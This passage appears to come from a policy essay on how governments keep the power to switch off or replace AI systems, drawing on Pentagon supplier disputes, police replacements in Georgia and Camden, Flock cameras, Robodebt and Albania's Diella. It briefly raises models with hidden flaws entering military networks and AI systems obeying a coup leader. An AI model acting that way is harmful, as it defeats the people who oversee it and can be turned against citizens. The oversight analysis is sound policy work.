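The comparison suggests a trade-off in where a military keeps its AI. If the supplier runs the model, the government can have it switched off quickly, but the supplier could also switch it off, or another department could have it switched off over an unrelated dispute. A copy on military servers protects operations from both, but then the people who depend on the model have to remove it themselves. For weapons and targeting, the local copy is probably the better choice, provided that someone outside the command that uses it controls the credentials that keep it running.

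### Preparing to do without a model

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic. The Pentagon now has agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and others for its classified networks. Having several suppliers makes each one easier to dismiss only if their models can take over one another's work at short notice. If one model handles targeting, another handles logistics, and neither can replace the other, the military cannot dismiss either supplier.

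Engineers can make models easier to replace by keeping data, instructions and records of past work outside the model, and by connecting everything through a standard interface. American law already requires major new weapons programmes to use modular designs where practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace a component without going back to its original maker. This approach works less well for AI. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way, and people who have spent months with one have learned which of its answers to distrust. Instructions written for Claude may also work badly with Grok. A system that uses only the features all models share will be easy to move from one model to another, but will make poor use of the best one.

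Certification also takes time. If approval takes a year, an approved reserve model will always be at least a year old, while the leading models change every few months. The Pentagon moved faster than that in 2026, so the process can evidently be shortened under pressure. But hurried approval also helps anyone trying to get a model with hidden flaws into a military network.

A defence ministry could test whether it can do without its main AI model by switching the model off for a day, first in exercises and later in routine work. Netflix has long used a similar method, running a program that switches off its own servers at random during working hours so that its engineers build systems that survive the loss. The ministry's tests would also reveal dependence that nobody had written down.

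For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose an office has to switch off its main model immediately and, without AI, manages a twelfth of its usual output. That fraction is the ratio of 20 minutes to four hours in the official's anecdote. Thirty weeks is about how long the Pentagon took in 2026, and the other times are invented.

| Preparation | Weeks until a replacement works | Output lost, in weeks of normal work |
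|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27.5 |
| Second model approved but not connected | 8 | 7.3 |
| Second model connected and used one day a month | 1 | 0.9 |

If the second model does the work 20 per cent less well, using it for 12 days a year loses 2.4 days of output, or about half a week. The rehearsals save the office from losing nearly 27 weeks of output in an emergency. On output alone, they are worthwhile if the chance of a sudden removal is above about 2 per cent a year. This calculation leaves out licences, certification and staff time, which could easily cost more than the lost output is worth. It also gives all work equal weight, although a worse answer about a target may kill someone.

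How a government treats a departing supplier matters too. Asad got his brother out of Damascus partly by making exile comfortable. Hegseth's designation, by contrast, threatened Anthropic's other business, even though the company had offered to help with the handover. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that expects to be ruined when it leaves has a reason to make itself hard to remove, for example by tying customers to tools that only work with its own model. A contract that fixed the length of the handover, the help required and the payment for it would leave both sides with less to dispute.

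Easier replacement also carries a political risk, because a government that can change models quickly can look for one that refuses less. The Pentagon's new suppliers accepted the "all lawful uses" principle. OpenAI says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The limit on weapons therefore depends largely on the government, which can change its own policy. For this reason, even a quick change of supplier should require a second approval from outside the executive.

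People can serve as the backup if no second model is ready. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Analysts could likewise spend some of their time assessing images or planning supplies without AI. This would preserve both their ability to work after an AI system is removed and the judgment they need to spot its bad answers. But working this way is slow, and staff will resent doing by hand what a machine does in minutes.

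Training staff to work without AI does not preserve the volume of work they did with it. If AI lets ten analysts do the work of 120, those ten can do only a twelfth of it by hand, so commanders have to decide in advance which twelfth matters most. People cannot do some tasks by hand, such as reading every intercepted message as it arrives or defending a network against attacks that unfold in seconds. A government that gives such a task to a single AI system has to accept that if it dismisses the system, the task will go undone until it finds a replacement.

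## Police forces and public offices that rely on AI

In 2004, Georgia deliberately dismissed its traffic police before their replacements were ready. The country had virtually no traffic police for about a month, according to Osmanov (2020) in *Police Reform in Georgia*. Little went wrong, and *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank history of the reforms, reports that many observers thought the roads became safer, because the officers had stopped cars only to collect bribes.

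### Two forces that were replaced

Accounts of the Georgian dismissals differ. The World Bank describes the government firing 16,000 traffic officers in a single day. Erica Marat's *Reforming the Police in Post-Soviet States* (2013), published by the U.S. Army War College, describes roughly the same number of dismissals over two years. The Economist reported in September 2004 that the interior minister had dismissed 12,000 officers and still had 3,500 to dismiss, so the slower version is probably right.

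According to Kakachia and O'Shea's *Why does police reform appear to have been more successful in Georgia*, the new patrol police that took over in Georgia kept only 15 per cent of the old officers, and the government raised police pay nine- or tenfold. Drivers now paid fines at a bank, and undercover officers checked whether their colleagues took bribes. Marat reports that public trust in the police rose from about 10 per cent in 2003 to 87 per cent nearly a decade later. In a 2010 survey of 86 countries cited in *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, only Finns saw their police as less corrupt than Georgians saw theirs.

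The officers had little chance of resisting. President Mikheil Saakashvili had just won election with about 97 per cent of the vote, and he controlled the army and the rest of the security forces. The traffic police had few allies and no heavy weapons. The government also offered them two months' pay and an amnesty for past crimes, which let them leave safely.

Without that backing, a government may be unable to remove an official, as happened in Kyrgyzstan. After a revolt overthrew the president in 2010, the provisional government tried to remove the mayor of Osh, the country's second-largest city, but the local police helped him stay. Kakachia and O'Shea report that people widely believed the mayor was paying the police. If so, the government had formal authority over the officers, but their income came from him.

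Georgia's reformers also started with the work that needed the least skill. An interior ministry official said they chose the traffic police because it was the easiest branch to replace, and that starting with the unit that fought organised crime would have caused trouble. Osmanov notes that the criminal police, whose work takes more expertise, kept a third of their old officers. The government still needed experienced detectives, even though it was popular and had an army behind it.

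Camden, New Jersey, took more care over the handover. In August 2012 the city and the surrounding county announced that a county force would replace the city police. New officers were training on Camden's streets by mid-March 2013 and took over on 1 May, according to *Camden Police Department (defunct)*. Giving a presidential guard nine months' notice would have been reckless, but New Jersey had courts and state troopers to enforce the decision. WHYY's *Rethinking police* (2020) reports that more than 300 officers lost their jobs and only half joined the new force, but WHYY's *Camden homicide rate drops, but remains at historic levels* (2014) puts the old force at 270 members.

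Camden's homicides fell from 67 in 2012 to 57 in 2013, and the city had none in the summer of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Camden had zero homicides this summer* (2025). City and county leaders credit the new police department. But The Journalist's Resource reports that Camden had 175 officers in 2011 and 411 by 2014, so the city more than doubled its police force as well as replacing it. In WHYY's *Camden's historic decline in crime requires context, say experts*, the criminologist John Shjarback also points to a national fall in crime.

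Broader evidence suggests that replacing a police force does not in itself reduce crime. *Disbanding police departments doesn't affect crime levels, says new report* (McCaig, 2022) describes a study by the economist Richard Boylan of 521 American cities that disbanded their police and handed the work to their counties. Overall crime rates did not change, and the police were involved in fewer deaths. The result on crime is less certain because these places may have become less likely to report their crime figures to the FBI. For a principal who wants to be able to dismiss an agent, unchanged crime rates are good news because they mean the work continued.

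Saakashvili replaced a Georgian police force that nobody could control with one that was honest with drivers but tightly controlled by whoever was in office. Just Security's *The Fatal Flaws in Georgia's National Police Modernization* argues that the reform created no independent body to oversee the new police. Riot police broke up opposition protests in 2007 and injured more than 240 people in June 2019, and governments of different parties have used force against demonstrators since.

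### Cameras that came back

Police departments now buy some of their capacity from technology companies, which raises the question of who holds the equipment when a contract ends. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, had 19 number-plate readers from Flock Safety. The company's cameras photograph passing vehicles, and its AI software lets police search the pictures by plate, colour or model. In August 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, in breach of state law.

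On 26 August Evanston ordered Flock to switch the cameras off and gave 30 days' notice that it was ending the contract. By 8 September the company had removed 15 of the 18 fixed cameras. About a week later, reporters from the Evanston RoundTable, a local news site, found that Flock had put them all back up, apparently without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras while it waited for Flock to take them down again. Flock disputed the city's right to end the contract early.

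Evanston's right to drop Flock did not give it control of the camera system. Flock normally owns the cameras it installs, keeps the pictures on its own servers, and runs the software that controls which other agencies can search them. Residents could not tell by looking whether a reinstalled camera was recording, and the city would have had to rely largely on Flock's word. Covering the lens was crude, but the city could do it and check it for itself.

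A city can still win a dispute like this, because it can sue, a court can send officers to enforce the judgment, and Flock has no troops to resist them. But a court cannot easily recover information that has already been shared. If another police force has searched the plates and saved the results, ending the contract or removing the cameras will not delete its copy.

A better contract would therefore establish, before any cameras are installed, that the city holds the keys that let outsiders search its data, receives its own copy of the search log, and may remove the equipment itself on a fixed date. These terms would be less convenient for Flock and might lose it some sales, since much of its network's value to police comes from searching other cities' cameras.

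A police department that cannot trace errors to an AI system will have trouble noticing a reason to stop using it. Draft One, made by the police supplier Axon, uses AI to draft police reports from body camera audio. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the product did not keep the original draft. If a report was wrong, nobody could compare the AI's text with the officer's changes to see whether the error came from the AI or the officer. That October, California passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft.

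### Weber's officials

Most of a state's work is done without weapons or cameras, by officials who keep files, assess claims and send payments. A minister who wants to dismiss these officials can call the police, but the German sociologist Max Weber thought them extremely hard to remove. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he called an established bureaucracy one of the social structures that are "hardest to destroy".

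He reasoned that a country depends on its officials because each masters a narrow task through training and long practice, and the tasks fit together. The country can replace any single clerk, but not the whole apparatus. If the officials stop work, the result is chaos, and the public cannot easily supply replacements who know what to do. Their political master is like an amateur facing experts, and the officials strengthen their position by keeping what they know secret.

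Weber added that the same apparatus, which is hard to do without, will readily work for anyone who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to replace only the top officials, because the rest have an interest in keeping the apparatus running. France had changed regimes repeatedly since Napoleon while its administration stayed much the same. When Bismarck was dismissed in 1890, after decades as Germany's dominant minister, he was surprised that his officials carried on with their work.

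He may have overstated how readily officials serve new masters. They can leak, delay or resign, as some did in the South Korean crisis of 2024. His description might fit an automated office better than one staffed by people.

### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat the use of AI in public offices as a principal-agent problem. They accept that AI systems may have no intentions, but argue that biased data, errors or a badly defined goal can still make a system's output differ from what the government wants. They identify three difficulties: officials may be unable to assess how the system reaches its decisions, citizens may have no effective way to contest those decisions, and the government may become dependent on the system.

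An office grows more dependent on an AI system as it loses the people who could do the work themselves. Suppose 100 caseworkers know how to assess claims by hand when a system takes over, and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year. After five years 44 are left, and after ten years only 20, most of them out of practice. The turnover rate is invented, but at any plausible rate the government can reverse its decision cheaply in the second year and only at great expense in the tenth. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because nobody has a reason to maintain the old skills while the system works well in its early years.

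They tested public reaction to this prospect on 1,198 people in Britain. Each read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions had people doing the work, some had AI doing it with clear benefits, and others added a warning about one of the three difficulties.

| Description | Perceived loss of control (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.5 |
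| The same, with a warning about dependence | 5.43 |
| The same, with a warning about contesting decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, with a warning about assessing decisions | 5.43 |

In the second row, hearing about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people felt they had less control. The rows with warnings are less surprising, since readers had just been told what could go wrong. The experiment measures opinions about dependence, not how quickly offices become dependent.

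Most evidence of lost skill comes from other kinds of work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that dropped a program that tracked clients' fixed assets, and found that the staff had forgotten how to do the job without it. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole fall. But the doctors had used AI for only a few months, far less time than a benefits office would keep such a system.

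### Three years to stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can also be slow to withdraw a system that it could easily switch off. The government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme applied a simple fixed rule and no machine learning, so how it worked was easy to understand.

The rule was wrong because Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided that income evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$6,500. If benefits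 fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system wrongly calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600.

Before 2016, officials checked such mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 the system raised up to 20,000 cases a week, and recipients had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

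Newspapers reported many complaints within months, and the national ombudsman criticised the scheme in April 2017. A lawyer in the welfare department had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that debts based on averaging were invalid. The government did not appeal, so his rulings settled only the individual cases, and the tribunal did not publish them.

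Lawsuits by legal aid lawyers in the state of Victoria finally forced the government to stop relying on averaging alone. The lawyers sued in the Federal Court in February 2019 on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The government then reduced her debt to zero, which threatened to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The lawyers brought another case for Deanna Amato. In September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging was unlawful. Ministers stopped relying on it alone in November 2019, more than three years after the launch, and conceded Amato's case a week later.

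Stopping the Australian system was technically easy and required no force. But the ministers and senior officials who could withdraw it had promised large savings from it, and some of them had reasons not to ask whether it was legal. Of the four requirements for effective revocability, the one the Pentagon had trouble meeting was continuing the work without Claude. In Australia, people noticed the fault early, but those with the power to decide did not want to act. The public, nominally the principal, had to go through a court.

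Undoing the scheme took much longer than switching it off. In May 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and staff had to work out who was owed what. From December 2020 it changed how recipients report earnings, using payroll data that employers send each pay period, so it no longer had to guess what people earned. A court approved a settlement in 2021 that included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. These payments could not make up for the harm to people who had spent years in distress over debts they did not owe. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them.

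### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to go further than any other leader when he presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister in September 2025. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people get documents. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

Legally, Diella is only software in the prime minister's charge. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Voters can remove him and parliament can question him, but neither can hold Diella to account separately. If Diella ever does decide tenders, the people who write its instructions, choose its data and enter the bids will have the real influence.

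In December 2025 a court placed the director of the state agency that developed Diella and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's own tenders. The allegations concerned the officials' conduct, not the software. But an AI system cannot keep procurement honest if a dishonest official controls it, and calling the system a minister may make that official harder to notice.

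### What an office can borrow from an army

Monitoring carries over well from armed forces to AI systems, and it can also keep an office's staff in practice. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a year, and the agency picks 2 per cent at random for caseworkers to decide without seeing the system's answer. If each caseworker can decide 400 claims a year, the agency needs five of them for these 2,000 claims. A faulty rule that affected one claim in ten would produce about 200 disagreements, which would be hard to miss. If the agency had to withdraw the system, the five caseworkers could train others, though they would be far too few to decide every claim themselves.

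Authority that expires unless renewed has to be adjusted for public offices. A weapon can usually stop firing safely when its permission expires, but people can't buy food if a pension system stops paying them. A legislature could instead put the expiry date only on the power to make new decisions against people, such as raising debts or cutting benefits, and let existing payments continue. Had Australia's Robodebt scheme needed renewal after a year, ministers would have had to defend it in Parliament soon after the ombudsman's report. A government with a majority might still have renewed it, so the law should also require ministers to publish the legal advice they rely on.

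Replacement works best if it begins before dismissal, as in Camden, where the new officers were on the streets six weeks before the old force closed. A public office can likewise run a new AI system alongside the old one and compare their decisions. Georgia left the job undone for a month, which is suitable only for work that can stop that long without harm.

Rival forces make much less sense, because a second benefits agency would not deter the first and claimants would have to deal with both. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen are a better outside check, but they need the power to stop a whole system. Carney's rulings helped the people whose cases he heard, while the same rule kept producing debts for others.

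A ruler who fears a coup may have reason to keep an army weak or divided, but a government is no safer when its payment system makes mistakes. The government can use the most capable system available, as long as it can replace that system. Police forces fall between armies and public offices because they are armed, and the officers in Osh helped to keep a mayor in power.

In a public office, the greater danger is that AI systems will obey the wrong person. If they were loyal only to a leader attempting an executive coup, that leader could use them to stop opponents' salaries, cancel their passports or remove their supporters from the electoral roll. Ministers need to be able to change general rules, but they seldom have a good reason to change the result for one named person. An AI system could refuse such instructions unless a caseworker outside the minister's office approved them. It could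 also send the person concerned a notice that gives the reason and explains how to appeal.
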